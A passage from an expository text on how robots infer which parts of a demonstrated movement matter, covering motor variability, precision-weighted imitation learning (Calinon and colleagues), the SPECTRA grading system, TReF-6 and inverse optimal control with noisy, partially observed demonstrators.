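Suppose the timing has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The position of a hand moving at 50 cm per second then has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that of a hand moving at 10 cm per second has one of 0.2 cm. This 25-fold difference in variance has nothing to do with what the person wants. Comparing the recordings at matching points along the path removes it.

Repetition also shapes a movement more directly. The direction, speed and curvature of a reach tend to resemble those of the reaches the person has just made, an effect known as use-dependent learning. Older habits can persist even when they conflict with the person's current goal. In one experiment in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, people had to respond to some colours and hold back on others. They were worse at holding back when the rule contradicted what the colours mean in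 everyday life, and feedback about their performance made no significant difference. Those go-or-stop responses were much simpler than carrying a cup, but someone who always passes the laptop on the left may do so only because they have done it before.

Tensing opposing muscles together also steadies a movement, because the stiffer joint springs back from a disturbance without a correction from the brain. Berret and Jean (2020), in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, simulated a six-muscle arm that pointed at a line. The planner fixed every muscle command in advance to limit both effort and variation across the line. The end points spread out along the line, as they do in people, although the controller received no feedback from the arm after the movement started.

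This pattern of variance therefore does not prove that people correct errors by feedback. It is still evidence of intent, because the planner set the stiffness to limit variation in the distance from the line.

The inference fails if the body cannot stiffen in one direction alone. In another simulation by Berret and Jean, a force pushed the hand further off course whenever it strayed sideways. The planner tensed the muscles to resist the force, which also stiffened the arm along the direction of travel because the muscle model could not produce purely sideways stiffness. People who faced such a force in earlier experiments stiffened their arms more selectively. But to the extent that a real arm has the same limitation, protecting one feature of a movement will also steady others that don't matter.

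Berret and Jean also had to add a penalty on acceleration to the simulation's cost function, because minimising effort and variance alone produced hand paths that were more curved than people's. The penalty favours smooth and fairly straight paths. If people do prefer such paths, that preference is part of their objective even though no instruction mentions it. A learner without a feature for it has to explain straight paths in some other way, and might infer, for example, that a person who carries a cup straight past a laptop doesn't mind being close to laptops.

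### Whether a deviation lasts

Variance doesn't capture the order in which deviations occur, which is also evidence of intent. If people correct a deviation, it fades, but if they ignore it, it lasts until noise happens to cancel it. In the two-hand task from earlier, 38 per cent of any deviation in the sum remains at the next step, compared with all of any deviation in the difference.

The surviving share is a ratio, so unlike raw variance, it does not depend on the units of measurement. It also avoids the problem of unequal noise, because uncorrected deviations last even in a feature with little noise.

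van Beers, Brenner and Smeets (2012), in *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions*, applied this test from one trial to the next. Six people made 200 reaches to each of three lines, 6 cm long, without seeing their hand. After each reach they saw where they had landed and received a score that depended only on their distance from the line. The researchers then computed the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each trial's result and the next one's. The results for one typical participant were:

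| Target | Across the line (relevant) | Along the line (incidental) |
|---|---|---|
| Line pointing away from the start | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| The same line turned by 45 degrees | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| Arc centred on the start | 0.04 | 0.12 |

With 200 trials, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.07, so this person's result along the arc is hard to distinguish from chance. But in every task van Beers and colleagues examined, the general pattern was that incidental deviations carried over to the next trial and relevant ones did not. The tasks included large gaze shifts, in which the eye and head rotations must add up to the required angle but can divide it in any way.

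Their explanation is that noise enters a movement in two places. Planning noise shifts the point a person aims at, and the shift stays until the person corrects it. Execution noise affects only the current movement. If e is the error on one trial and B is the share of it that the person corrects, then

next aim = current aim − B·e + planning noise.

Along the line, B is zero and the aim drifts. Across the line, the person has to correct without knowing which kind of noise caused the error. Van Beers and colleagues assume that planning noise makes up 21 per cent of the combined variance. On that assumption, the spread is smallest when B is about 0.4, and the correlation between successive errors is then zero. At this value of B, 60 per cent of a shift in aim survives each correction, which pushes successive errors in the same direction. But the person also corrects for execution noise that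 will not recur, which pushes the next reach the other way, and the two effects cancel.

In this test, a lasting deviation is good evidence that the person isn't steering that feature back to a particular value. A deviation that vanishes by the next trial is weaker evidence that they are, because a fixed habit with fresh noise on every trial also gives a correlation of zero. The distance from the wall in the five carries would also give a correlation of zero if all its variation came from measurement error.

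Even a lasting deviation can have causes other than indifference. *Motor Variability Arises from a Slow Random Walk in Neural State* (2014) found both slow drift and faster fluctuations in monkeys' reaches and in the movements of professional baseball pitchers. Pitchers care where the ball goes, so if part of the drift affects that, it has lasted because they didn't notice it or couldn't remove it.

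The test can also uncover goals that nobody set. Dingwell, John and Cusumano (2010), in *Do humans optimally exploit redundancy to control step variability in walking?*, studied people on a treadmill. A long, slow stride and a short, quick one can give the same speed, so walkers can hold a constant speed while the length and duration of their strides vary together. The walkers strongly corrected deviations in speed at every stride and largely ignored variations that left speed unchanged. They corrected speed slightly too much, so they were not quite optimal. The treadmill did not require constant speed from one stride to the next. This is encouraging for a learner, because consistent correction revealed a goal that was not part of the task. However, a robot might also copy a personal preference as if the task depended on it.

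*Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013) uses the order of deviations to argue against the minimal intervention principle. Twelve people held a small object still between the thumb and two fingers for 68 seconds at a time. If all three digits squeeze harder together, the object doesn't move, but if the thumb alone presses harder, it does. Over 98 per cent of the variation in force came from squeezing together, and less than 2 per cent came from changes that move the object. Judged by variance alone, these results fit the principle very well.

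They then measured how far the forces strayed from their trend in windows of different lengths. The typical distance F grows with the length n of the window roughly as

F(n) ∝ n^α.

If successive changes are independent, α is 0.5. A smaller value means changes tend to reverse, as they would if the person were correcting them, and a larger value means they tend to continue. At some time scales, α was below 0.5 for the squeezing force, which people should leave alone under the principle. At other time scales, α was 0.5 or more for the forces that move the object. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas conclude that control is a matter of degree and that its strength depends on the time scale.

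However, the squeezing force is a doubtful example of an incidental feature. People who squeeze too weakly will drop the object, and squeezing hard is tiring. In Todorov and Jordan's terms, large changes in the squeeze affect the cost-to-go, so the theory predicts some correction. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas also expect people to intervene when an incidental force drifts across some boundary. Their finding is a stronger objection to the learner's rule than to the theory, because the feature with 98 per cent of the variation was one that people kept within limits, much as a person might keep a cup at least 10 cm from a laptop.

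Cashaback, McGregor and Gribble (2015), in *The human motor system alters its reaching movement plan*, found that people also change how they plan a reach when they meet forces that are irrelevant to it. So a response to a disturbance is not conclusive evidence of intent either.

The test by time needs far more data than a robot's teacher usually provides. Van Beers and colleagues needed 200 reaches per target. The laptop distances in the five carries have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.50, but with only five values the standard error is about 0.45, and even completely unrelated values would give −0.2 on average. The figure is therefore not evidence that the person overcorrected on every carry and cared a great deal about the laptop.

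A single carry contains hundreds of successive moments, and a learner could track the cup's tilt or its distance from the laptop from one moment to the next. But the arm's mechanics also make neighbouring moments similar, as Rácz and Valero-Cuevas point out, so some persistence will appear even in features the person controls closely. And each carry passes the laptop only once, so the learner has few chances to see whether the person corrects a deviation that brings the cup too close.

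## Reading task constraints from the spread of several demonstrations

Someone who teaches a robot by demonstration usually records the task between four and ten times. That is far too few to test whether deviations persist from one recording to the next, so robot programmers compare the recordings at each stage of the task. The robot has to stay close to the recordings where they agree but may stray where they differ.

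Calinon, Guenter and Billard turned this idea into a complete procedure in their 2007 paper *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*. A teacher stood behind a small humanoid robot and moved its arms by hand while sensors in its joints recorded the motion. The tasks were to move a chess queen two squares forward, to put a bucket in a particular place, and to bring a piece of sugar to the robot's mouth.

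### From recordings to a mean and a spread

Calinon and colleagues align the recordings by dynamic time warping, so that errors of timing don't count as variation in position. For two recordings, a computer fills a table with the distance h(i, j) between moment i of one and moment j of the other. It then finds the cheapest route through the table from the shared start to the shared end, without ever going back in time. The cost γ of the cheapest route to each cell follows from its neighbours:

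γ(i, j) = h(i, j) + min{γ(i−1, j−1), γ(i−1, j), γ(i, j−1)}.

The route pairs matching moments across the recordings. Because it minimizes the differences between paired moments, it probably removes a little real variation. Alignment also removes information about pace, so a learner given only the aligned recordings cannot tell whether the teacher always slowed down beside the laptop.

Before aligning the recordings, Calinon and colleagues compress them by keeping only the directions that account for 98 per cent of the variation. This can discard a direction that varies little because the task constrains it. For a writing task, they suggest keeping the two dimensions of the writing surface, which would drop the distance between pen and paper, even though a writer holds that distance steadier than anything else. The part of the cost function that scores the hand's path would then no longer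 penalise lifting the pen.

The next step is to fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell-shaped distributions. Each Gaussian covers one stretch of the movement and describes time and position together. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how much each Gaussian accounts for each data point and refitting the Gaussians using those estimates. A penalty on extra parameters limits the number of Gaussians, which was between four and seven for each kind of movement data in these tasks.

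To see how a mixture yields a mean and a spread for each moment, take a single invented Gaussian for part of a carry. Its mean is at 2 seconds and 30 cm, its variances are 0.25 s² and 17 cm², and the covariance of time and position is 2 cm·s. Given a time t, the standard formulas for a Gaussian are

mean position = 30 + (2/0.25)(t − 2) = 30 + 8(t − 2),

remaining variance = 17 − 2²/0.25 = 1.

The cup's travel at 8 cm per second accounts for 16 of the 17 cm². The spread that matters is the remaining 1 cm², which comes from differences between the carries at the same moment.

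Finally, Calinon and colleagues invert the covariance matrix for each moment. The result is the precision matrix, which they use as the weight in a cost function:

cost = (x − x̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − x̂).

Here x is the robot's position, x̂ is the mean of the demonstrations and Σ̂ is their covariance. The penalty for a 1 cm deviation is a hundred times as large where the standard deviation is 1 mm as where it is 1 cm. This weighting may differ from the one in the demonstrator's cost function, but it gives the robot a function to minimise.

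### One reach seen from two objects

The spread also depends on the coordinates used to measure the movement. For the bucket task, Calinon and colleagues describe the same movement by the joint angles and by the hands' positions in the room and relative to the bucket. The hands' positions relative to the bucket hardly varied as they grasped it, about a third of the way through. Their positions in the room hardly varied at the end, because the bucket always went to the same place.

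An invented example shows how a learner can use this. A person picks up a cup and puts it on a coaster three times, with all positions measured along a single line. The cup starts at 10, 22 and 16 cm, and the coaster is at 80, 74 and 92 cm. The table gives the hand's position relative to each object.

| Moment | Relative to cup (cm) | Variance | Relative to coaster (cm) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
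| Grasping | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | −70, −51, −76 | 170 |
| Halfway | 35, 28, 36 | 19 | −35, −24, −40 | 67 |
| Putting down | 70, 52, 77 | 166 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |

Now the cup is at 40 cm and the coaster at 100 cm. Halfway through the movement, the average offset from the cup is 33 cm, which puts the hand at 73 cm. The average offset from the coaster is −33 cm, which puts it at 67 cm. The learner weights each prediction by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

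position = (73/19 + 67/67) / (1/19 + 1/67) = 71.7 cm.

The same calculation gives 40.3 cm for the grasp, where the result depends almost entirely on the cup's frame, and 100.3 cm for putting the cup down, where it depends almost entirely on the coaster's. The shift from one object to the other happens without anyone having to program it.

Calinon, Bruno and Caldwell, in *A Task-Parameterized Probabilistic Model with Minimal Intervention Control*, apply this method to positions and orientations. They used six demonstrations to teach a robot arm to carry a peg from one hollow cone to another. The arm then produced smooth paths for four new arrangements of the cones.

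When the teacher moves the objects between demonstrations, the learner can work out how much variation to expect without control, which it couldn't do for the five carries of the cup. The distance between the cup and the coaster has a variance of 156 cm². If the person whose demonstrations are in the table ignores the coaster while grasping the cup, the hand's distance from the coaster should vary by about the same amount, and the observed variance of 170 cm² fits this well. When the person puts the cup down, the variance is only 0.33 cm², so they must be steering towards the coaster.

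An object that does not move provides no such baseline. The first cone stood in the same place in all six training demonstrations of the peg task, so the recordings could not show whether the movement was meant to start at the cone or at that spot in the room. The robot adapted when the experimenters later moved the cone, but they had given it only two frames to choose from, one for each cone. With a third frame for the room, the data would have supported both explanations equally.

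The rule for combining frames also treats them as independent evidence, although they describe the same recordings. If the cup always stood on a saucer that moved with it, adding a frame for the saucer would roughly double the precision of the grasp and make the robot stiffer, without adding new information about the person.

### What counts as a large spread

A teacher can rearrange objects on a table but not the joints of an arm, so researchers have looked for other ways to decide whether a feature varies a lot. In the 2004 box-pushing experiment, Billard and colleagues used the proportion of each kind of push to weight the possible strategies. This avoids the problem of units but works only for countable events. They also warn that adding separate scores may not work when the features are correlated.

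A year later, Calinon, Guenter and Billard measured the baseline directly in *Goal-Directed Imitation in a Humanoid Robot*. Someone moved their arms at random around the setup for one minute, and the researchers used the largest standard deviation from that minute to represent no control at all. A feature that varied this much across the demonstrations got a weight of 0, and one that varied no more than the sensors' error got a weight of 1.

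This is a sensible measure of how much each feature would vary if nobody controlled it, but here it hardly separated the features. The demonstrator reached for coloured dots on a table five times in a row from the same starting position, and all 14 weights fell between 0.73 and 1.00. The robot could not satisfy every requirement because its arm was too short to reach across its body to the dot. With equal priorities, it copied the gesture and missed the dot. The experimenters then ignored the choice of hand and gave the dot four times the priority of the joint angles, and the robot touched the dot with its nearer hand. Children tend to do the same in the psychological study that inspired the experiment. Calinon and colleagues concede that they could not derive these priorities from statistics alone.

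In their later work on the humanoid, they attribute part of this problem to the teacher. An expert teacher varies the demonstrations as much as the task permits, while a naive one may repeat the task the same way each time. So the spread in a good set of demonstrations is partly deliberate, not just uncorrected noise, and a teacher who doesn't know to vary them may make every detail look important.

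In *Automatic selection of task spaces for imitation learning*, Mühlig, Gienger and colleagues (2009) supplement statistical measures with other cues because, in their view, such measures cannot explain importance in every kind of movement. Three of the same researchers give an example in a Honda Research Institute Europe patent, *Robot with automatic selection of task-specific representations for imitation learning*. A teacher shakes a ball to draw attention to it and then puts it in a basket, several times from different starting positions. The shaking limits the robot's choice to descriptions that involve the ball. Of these, the robot picks the ball's position relative to the basket, because it varies least between demonstrations.

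The other example is a gesture with one arm. The idle arm hangs still every time, so it varies less than any other part of the body, and a robot that relied on variance would learn to keep it still. But holding an arm still can also be the point of a gesture. People seldom hold a tiring posture without a reason, so the robot fits the teacher's motion to a simulated human body and estimates effort from the joint torques and discomfort from the distance to a resting posture.

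These cues help exactly when low variance is ambiguous, but they can also mislead. A demonstrator may lean uncomfortably around a chair even though the lean is incidental to the task, and holding a cup level in front of the chest is easy even when the task requires it.

In *Task Space Retrieval Using Inverse Feedback Control*, Jetchev and Toussaint (2011) criticise earlier selection methods for considering only a small pool of descriptions. Their own method doesn't use variance, though they don't show that variance selects badly. They marked eight points on a robot hand and the object it had to grasp, computed 224 relative positions and distances, and removed the redundant ones, which left 100 features. The learner then looked for a cost function that falls during each demonstration and is lower for the demonstrated postures than for ones with random noise added to the joints. The noise is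 a baseline that shows how each feature changes when nobody controls the joints.

A penalty on the size of the weights reduced many of them to zero, leaving about 40 features. The distances between the fingers and the object mattered most. The best learned models scored 0.08 and the demonstrator scored 0.06, where any score below 0.25 is a good grasp. The demonstrator was a program written for grasping, so the result does not show how well the method works despite human habits.

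### Following each moment as closely as its precision suggests

A robot could take the mean path from the demonstrations and follow it equally tightly throughout. Calinon and colleagues use the precision to decide where tracking is worth the effort. Their minimal intervention controller for the peg task minimises the sum over time of

(x̂ − x)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x) + uᵀ R u,

where Q is the precision matrix for that moment, u is the command and R is the price of effort. The solution comes from the same kind of backward calculation as in the two-hand task. With that task's simple dynamics and R = 1, a robot repeating the reach from cup to coaster would remove 79 per cent of a deviation at each step if the precision stayed as high as at the cup. At the precision found halfway, it would remove 23 per cent.

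The peg controller guided the peg firmly out of the first cone, relaxed on the way to the second, and stiffened again there. Compared with a controller of constant stiffness, it reduced the total acceleration of the joints by 36 per cent and the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 55 per cent. The size of these reductions depends on R and the stiffness of the comparison controller, both of which the experimenters chose. The spread of the demonstrations shows which directions and moments need more precision than others, but not how to weigh that precision against effort.

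Weighting by precision leads to compromises when requirements conflict. For example, a humanoid may have to touch one target with each hand, but need to lean 10 cm to the left to reach one and 10 cm to the right to reach the other. If both tasks have the same precision, it stays upright and misses each target by 10 cm. Under a strict priority, it would reach one target and miss the other by 20 cm, which is better if, say, one hand is holding a full cup. The less important task may then use only joint movements along the more important task's uncontrolled manifold, which are the movements that leave that task undisturbed.

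Silvério, Calinon and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations*, teach a robot which task to prioritise when tasks conflict. They treat each possible priority order as a candidate, much as the earlier work treated each object as a candidate frame, and use the variability of the demonstrations to find the order the teacher followed. After demonstrations that favoured the left hand, their humanoid tracked the left target and followed the right one as closely as that allowed. It did the reverse after demonstrations that favoured the right hand. The experimenter has to list the possible orders in advance. The demonstrations must contain conflicts, because if both hands can always reach their targets, either order explains the recordings equally well.

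Silvério and colleagues use the same method to choose between copying the demonstrator's hand positions and copying the joint angles. Their example is shaking a bottle, which requires placing the hands correctly to grasp it and then moving the shoulders rhythmically to shake it. They convert the spread of hand positions into a spread of joint angles so that the two can be compared, then give more weight at each moment to whichever is more consistent across demonstrations.

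### Grading a movement against the spread

Researchers can also use the same constraints to judge a movement a robot has already made. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a system that grades how precisely a robot handles rigid objects. It starts from 30 successful demonstrations of a task, divided into stages such as approach, grasp and release. At ten points in each stage, it compares one object's position and orientation relative to another across the demonstrations.

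Genua and colleagues put orientation and position in the same units by converting every shift or turn into the typical distance it moves six points on the object's surface. They then find the principal directions of the covariance matrix, each a combination of shifting and turning, and call a direction constrained if its standard deviation is below 4 mm. A movement loses marks only for deviations in constrained directions that exceed a tolerance, which they set from the demonstrations' deviations. The final score Q ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the objects end up in the wrong place.

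Across seven simulated tasks, the inferred number of constrained directions was correct in 166 of 176 checks, or 94 per cent. Rolling a peg by 45 degrees on its way to a hole reduced the average score from 0.99 to 0.56. Tilting a sphere by the same angle lowered it only from 0.99 to 0.92, because a sphere's orientation doesn't matter and had varied freely in the demonstrations.

Scripts, not people, produced these demonstrations, and the correct answers for the 176 checks counted a direction as constrained even if only the script had fixed it. The 94 per cent therefore measures how well SPECTRA detects consistency, whatever the reason for it. A real robot arm stacked cubes successfully but lost marks for holding them 4 to 7 mm off-centre, because the script had always grasped them within 0.2 mm of the centre. Genua and colleagues point out that if every demonstration placed a can with its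 label facing the user, that orientation would become a requirement. They see this as a way to teach preferences, but the system would also turn an accidental habit into a requirement.

The grades agree with human judgement. Fifteen people rated 105 attempts by three learned robot controllers, and the rank correlation between Q and their average ratings was 0.81. The correlation is this high partly because Q and the raters both gave failures low scores. Among the 81 successful attempts it was 0.61, compared with 0.42 for path length, the best alternative. For closing a drawer, however, Q's correlation among successes was only 0.22, while that for smoothness of movement was 0.54. People evidently care about some qualities that the spread of object positions doesn't capture.

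Genua and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. For each of two tasks, they took 180 remote-controlled demonstrations and trained one controller on the 100 with the highest scores and another on 100 chosen at random. The controllers trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on both tasks, compared with 5 and 6 of 10 for those trained on random ones. The result is promising but needs repeating, because each controller came from a single training run and a gap as large as 9 to 5 would arise about one time in seven even if selection made no difference.

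### Two routes, too few demonstrations, or only one

A mean and a covariance describe one way of doing a task. Suppose the cup passes 30 cm to the left of a laptop in half the demonstrations and 30 cm to the right in the other half, with a variance of 1 cm² within each group. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them would have its mean directly over the laptop and a variance of 901 cm². The learner would then treat the route as almost unconstrained and the middle as the best choice.

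Using two Gaussians does not solve the problem by itself. Each fits one route, but the step that reads off a position for each moment averages them, which again puts the cup over the laptop. The formula that Calinon and colleagues give for the combined covariance makes matters worse. It multiplies each Gaussian's covariance by the square of its share and adds up the results:

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.5 cm².

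This leaves out the distance between the two routes. The robot would therefore follow a path that nobody demonstrated, and follow it more tightly than the demonstrators followed their own.

The remedy is to separate the strategies before averaging. In the sugar task, the teacher used the left hand in four demonstrations and the right hand in another four, and Calinon and colleagues trained a separate model for each. For a new position of the sugar, the robot scores the movement with each arm and uses the arm with the better score. The hand someone used is easy to see, but other strategies may be harder to tell apart. SPECTRA has a related weakness, since it would give a low score to a good strategy that does not appear in its demonstrations.

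A small sample also gives a poor estimate of the spread. If a feature follows a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its variance runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the sample variance with 5 demonstrations, and from 0.63 to 1.8 times with 30. Small samples can also make a task look more constrained than it is. An object can shift in three directions and turn in three, but deviations from the mean of 5 demonstrations span at most four dimensions, so at least two directions must show no variation. When Genua and colleagues reduced SPECTRA's demonstrations from 30 to 5, SPECTRA treated such directions as tightly controlled, and its accuracy fell from 94 to 82 per cent. Recording more demonstrations helps, as does compressing the data first if the compression keeps the right directions.

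A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of data as evidence that the person allows variation. If it has never seen the cup near a window, its prediction there should be very uncertain, but this doesn't mean that the person allows the cup to go anywhere. A single variance cannot distinguish these cases, so uncertainty-aware controllers estimate both the spread among demonstrations and the uncertainty that comes from having few or no demonstrations nearby. For the latter, they can use a method such as Gaussian process regression, in which the uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The robot can then follow its path loosely where demonstrations are plentiful and vary widely, but where data are missing, it would be wiser to slow down, let a person guide the arm, or ask for another demonstration.

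With one demonstration there is no spread to measure, so the learner needs some other assumption. Ding, Wang and Fitzgerald (2025), in *TReF-6*, assume that one fixed point in the scene shapes the movement. When a hand opens a cupboard door at a steady speed, for instance, its acceleration always points towards the hinge. Their method searches for the point p towards which the recorded accelerations point most consistently, by maximising

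S(p) = −(1/T) Σ ‖(p − xₜ)/‖p − xₜ‖ − aₜ‖,

where xₜ is the position at time t, aₜ is the acceleration and T is the number of time steps. (They add a tiny constant to the inner denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that handles images and text, GPT-4o, then describes what lies at this point, such as the edge of a door. Other software finds the same feature in a new scene, and the robot repeats the movement relative to it.

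In simulations where the true point lay in a cube 10 units wide, the average error was 0.03 units without noise and 0.58 with the strongest noise. Ding and colleagues then gave a real robot arm one demonstration of each of three tasks and changed the scene. They compared their method with a standard one that reproduces the shape of a movement without such a frame.

| Task | TReF-6 | Standard method |
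|---|---|---|
| Dropping an object onto a rod | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Opening a cabinet door | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Wiping a tilted board | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The standard method was given help, such as the location of the door handle, so the comparison is not biased against it. Many of TReF-6's failures came from the cameras and the image software, which confused coloured rods or wrongly estimated the tilt of a surface. TReF-6 also failed in all three trials with the hinge at the top of the door, but succeeded in all three with the hinge at the bottom.

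The geometry of one movement can suggest which part of a scene to measure from, but it cannot show how closely the robot has to follow the path or whether the curve served a purpose. Someone who walks around a chair to reach a colleague's desk also accelerates towards the inside of the bend, so the point that best explains the curve may be the chair, even though the person was heading for the desk.

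## Working back from movement to the cost function

The weights that Calinon and colleagues take from the precision of the demonstrations need not be the demonstrator's own. To recover those, the learner needs a model that predicts how a person with given weights would move. Inverse optimal control runs such a model backwards and looks for the weights that best explain the recorded movements:

P(weights | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | weights) × P(weights).

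P(weights) is what the learner believed about the weights before seeing the demonstrations. The likelihood, P(demonstrations | weights), has to come from the model, and methods differ mainly in how they compute it.

### Turning costs into probabilities

A simple model assumes that people usually take the cheaper option, but not always. Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015), in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, trace the maximum entropy model to work that Ziebart and others published in 2008. It makes the probability of a movement fall exponentially with its cost:

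P(movement) = exp(−cost) / sum of exp(−cost) over all possible movements.

This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same average features as the demonstrations, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

Carries 1 and 4 of the full cup cost 2·w_tilt + 38·w_laptop and 3·w_tilt + 2·w_laptop. If w_tilt is 1 and w_laptop is 0.01, the costs are 2.38 and 3.02, and a person choosing between only these two routes takes the first with probability 0.65. If both weights are ten times as large, the probability rises to 0.998. So multiplying all the weights now does change the predictions, because larger weights describe a more consistent person. Many researchers write the formula as exp(−β·cost), where the rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's behaviour follows their objective, but the data determine only the product of β and the weights.

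The model also deals with the problem that zero weights fit every demonstration. Suppose there is a third route that tips the cup by 30 degrees, and the person never takes it. With zero weights, the model assigns each route a probability of one third, so the absence of the third route from the demonstrations is evidence against zero weights.

For a quadratic cost, the formula gives a familiar result. Let

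cost = ½ (x − x̂)ᵀ W (x − x̂),

where x is the position at some moment, x̂ is the best position and W is the matrix of weights. Then exp(−cost) is a Gaussian with mean x̂ and covariance W⁻¹, so its precision matrix is exactly W. (Without the ½ it is 2W, which only changes the scale.) If people behaved this way, Calinon and colleagues' method would recover the demonstrator's weights.

### Why precision is a poor measure of weight

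This derivation treats each position as a free choice. But a person who corrects a movement as it unfolds only chooses commands, and noise from the body then moves the hand as well. The two-hand task, in which the person has to keep the sum s of two deviations at zero, shows how much this matters. Keep the noise variance and the price of effort at 1, and let the cost of each step be w·s² plus the squared commands. The earlier calculation, repeated for three values of w, gives:

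| Weight w | Share of deviation corrected per step | Variance of s | Precision of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

The weight rises 16-fold, but the precision rises by only about half. New noise of variance 1 enters after every correction, so the precision of s cannot exceed 1, however much the person cares about it. For very small weights, the precision is roughly 2√w, so it isn't proportional to the weight there either.

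Unequal noise can even reverse the order of the features. A feature with weight 0.25 and noise variance 0.5 has a precision of 1.26, higher than the 0.97 of a feature with weight 4 and noise variance 1.

### Inverting the two-hand task

The learner can do better by inverting the controller itself. If k is the share of the deviation that the person corrects at each step and S·s² is the cost-to-go, the earlier equations become

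k = S/(1 + S) and S = w + S/(1 + S).

The first gives S = k/(1 − k). Putting this into the second gives

w = k/(1 − k) − k = k²/(1 − k).

This is the weight relative to effort. For k = 0.618 it is 1, as it should be.

The learner still has to find k. One way is to use the variance, which settles at

V = σ² / (1 − (1 − k)²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the true noise variance is 1, so that the learner observes V = 1.17. If it assumes a noise variance of 0.5, it concludes that the person corrects only 24 per cent of each deviation and infers a weight of about 0.08. An error of 10 per cent in the assumed noise is enough to cause trouble: a value of 0.9 leads to a weight of 0.56, and a value of 1.1 leads to a weight of 2.3. Above 1.17 there is no answer at all, because no amount of correction makes the spread smaller than the noise. The variance is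 most sensitive to these mistakes when the person controls the feature well, which is when the learner most needs an accurate answer.

The order of the deviations offers another way. The part of a deviation that survives each step is 1 − k, and this is also the correlation ρ between successive deviations. Therefore

w = (1 − ρ)²/ρ.

The noise variance cancels out. For the difference between the hands, which the person never corrects, ρ approaches 1 and the inferred weight approaches 0. But even with 200 steps and a true weight of 1, the 95 per cent interval for the inferred weight runs from about 0.5 to 2.2.

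The formula holds only if the person's control is stationary, meaning that they correct the same share at every step. The learner must also observe s without error, the person must see s without delay, and the noise must not depend on the command. The next table shows what the formula gives when one of these conditions fails and the true weight is 1.

| What the learner overlooks | Inferred weight |
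|---|---|
| The data come from the last correction before a fixed end, where k is 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The recording adds measurement error of variance 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The person sees s one step late | 0.17 |
| Each hand's command adds noise with half the command's size | 0.82 |

A delay in responding makes an attentive person look careless. Measurement error has the opposite effect, because deviations seem to vanish from one moment to the next, as if the person had corrected them. Camera recordings of people involve both.

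### An observer who models the demonstrator's beliefs

The remedy is to put delays, imperfect sensing and signal-dependent noise into the model. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) worked out how to compute the likelihood for one such model, by Todorov, which has linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

The demonstrator has an inference problem of their own, since they never know exactly where their hand is. At each moment they hold an estimate x̃ of the state and give the command

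u = −L·x̃,

where the matrix L plays the part of k. They then predict the next state and adjust the prediction using what they see and feel. A second matrix, K, determines how far they trust their senses over the prediction.

The observer sees the true states but not the demonstrator's sensations, estimates or commands. This makes the likelihood hard to compute, because a hand at the same place with the same velocity may move differently depending on where the person believes it is. That belief depends on everything that has happened so far. Schultheis and colleagues solve this by keeping a Gaussian distribution over the demonstrator's possible estimates. For any candidate cost function, the computation runs as follows:

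1. Find the L and K that a person with this cost function would use.
2. Starting from the current distribution over the person's estimate, predict their next state and next estimate together.
3. Compare the prediction with the state that the recording shows. The probability density there is this moment's contribution to the likelihood.
4. Use the recorded state to revise the distribution over the person's estimate, and go on to the next moment.

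The product of all the contributions is the likelihood of the recording, and a search program tries different costs until it finds those with the highest likelihood. Step 2 needs an approximation because the resulting distribution is not Gaussian when the size of the noise depends on a command that the observer is unsure of. Schultheis and colleagues replace it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. If the recording contains only positions, the same steps work with velocity and acceleration treated as additional hidden quantities.

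They tested the method on simulated single-joint reaches, where the cost function had unknown weights for effort, final velocity and final acceleration. Using 100 reaches for each estimate, they recovered the weights with a typical error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, where errors count as ratios. A version that ignored signal-dependent noise had an error of 1.766. A simpler method still had an error of 0.702 when they gave it the average size of the noise, which a researcher with real data would not know. So the learner has to know that the noise grows with the command, as well as how noisy the person is on average.

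These simulations are a best case, because the reaches came from the same model that the method assumes, and the method was given everything about that model except the weights. The paper's only real movements come from a rhesus monkey that reached from a central point to surrounding targets for a reward. Reaches simulated with the inferred weights look much like the monkey's, but nobody knows the monkey's true weights, so this shows only that the model can reproduce the movements.

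### Needing the light and liking it

An observer that models what the demonstrator can see can also try to tell whether an action served the goal or gathered information. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) extend the method to non-linear dynamics, such as those of an arm with two joints. They approximate the dynamics near the recorded path as linear, then track the demonstrator's beliefs much as before. Their model also allows for some maximum entropy randomness in the demonstrator's choices, in addition to noise from the body and the senses.

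The clearest example is a simulated agent that has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The agent senses its own position less accurately the farther it is from the light, so it goes to the light first to find out where it is and then heads for the target. An observer could explain the detour by the agent's uncertainty about its position or by a preference for being near the light. The agent had no such preference, and from 100 of its paths the method estimated both the uncertainty and the preference close to their true values. A maximum entropy method without a model of the agent's senses found the right target but attributed the detour to a preference for that part of the room.

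A robot would make the same mistake if it learned from someone who carries a cup along the bright side of a corridor. If the person chose that side only to see the brim, a robot with a good tilt sensor can take the shorter route along the dark side, but not if the person was avoiding something there.

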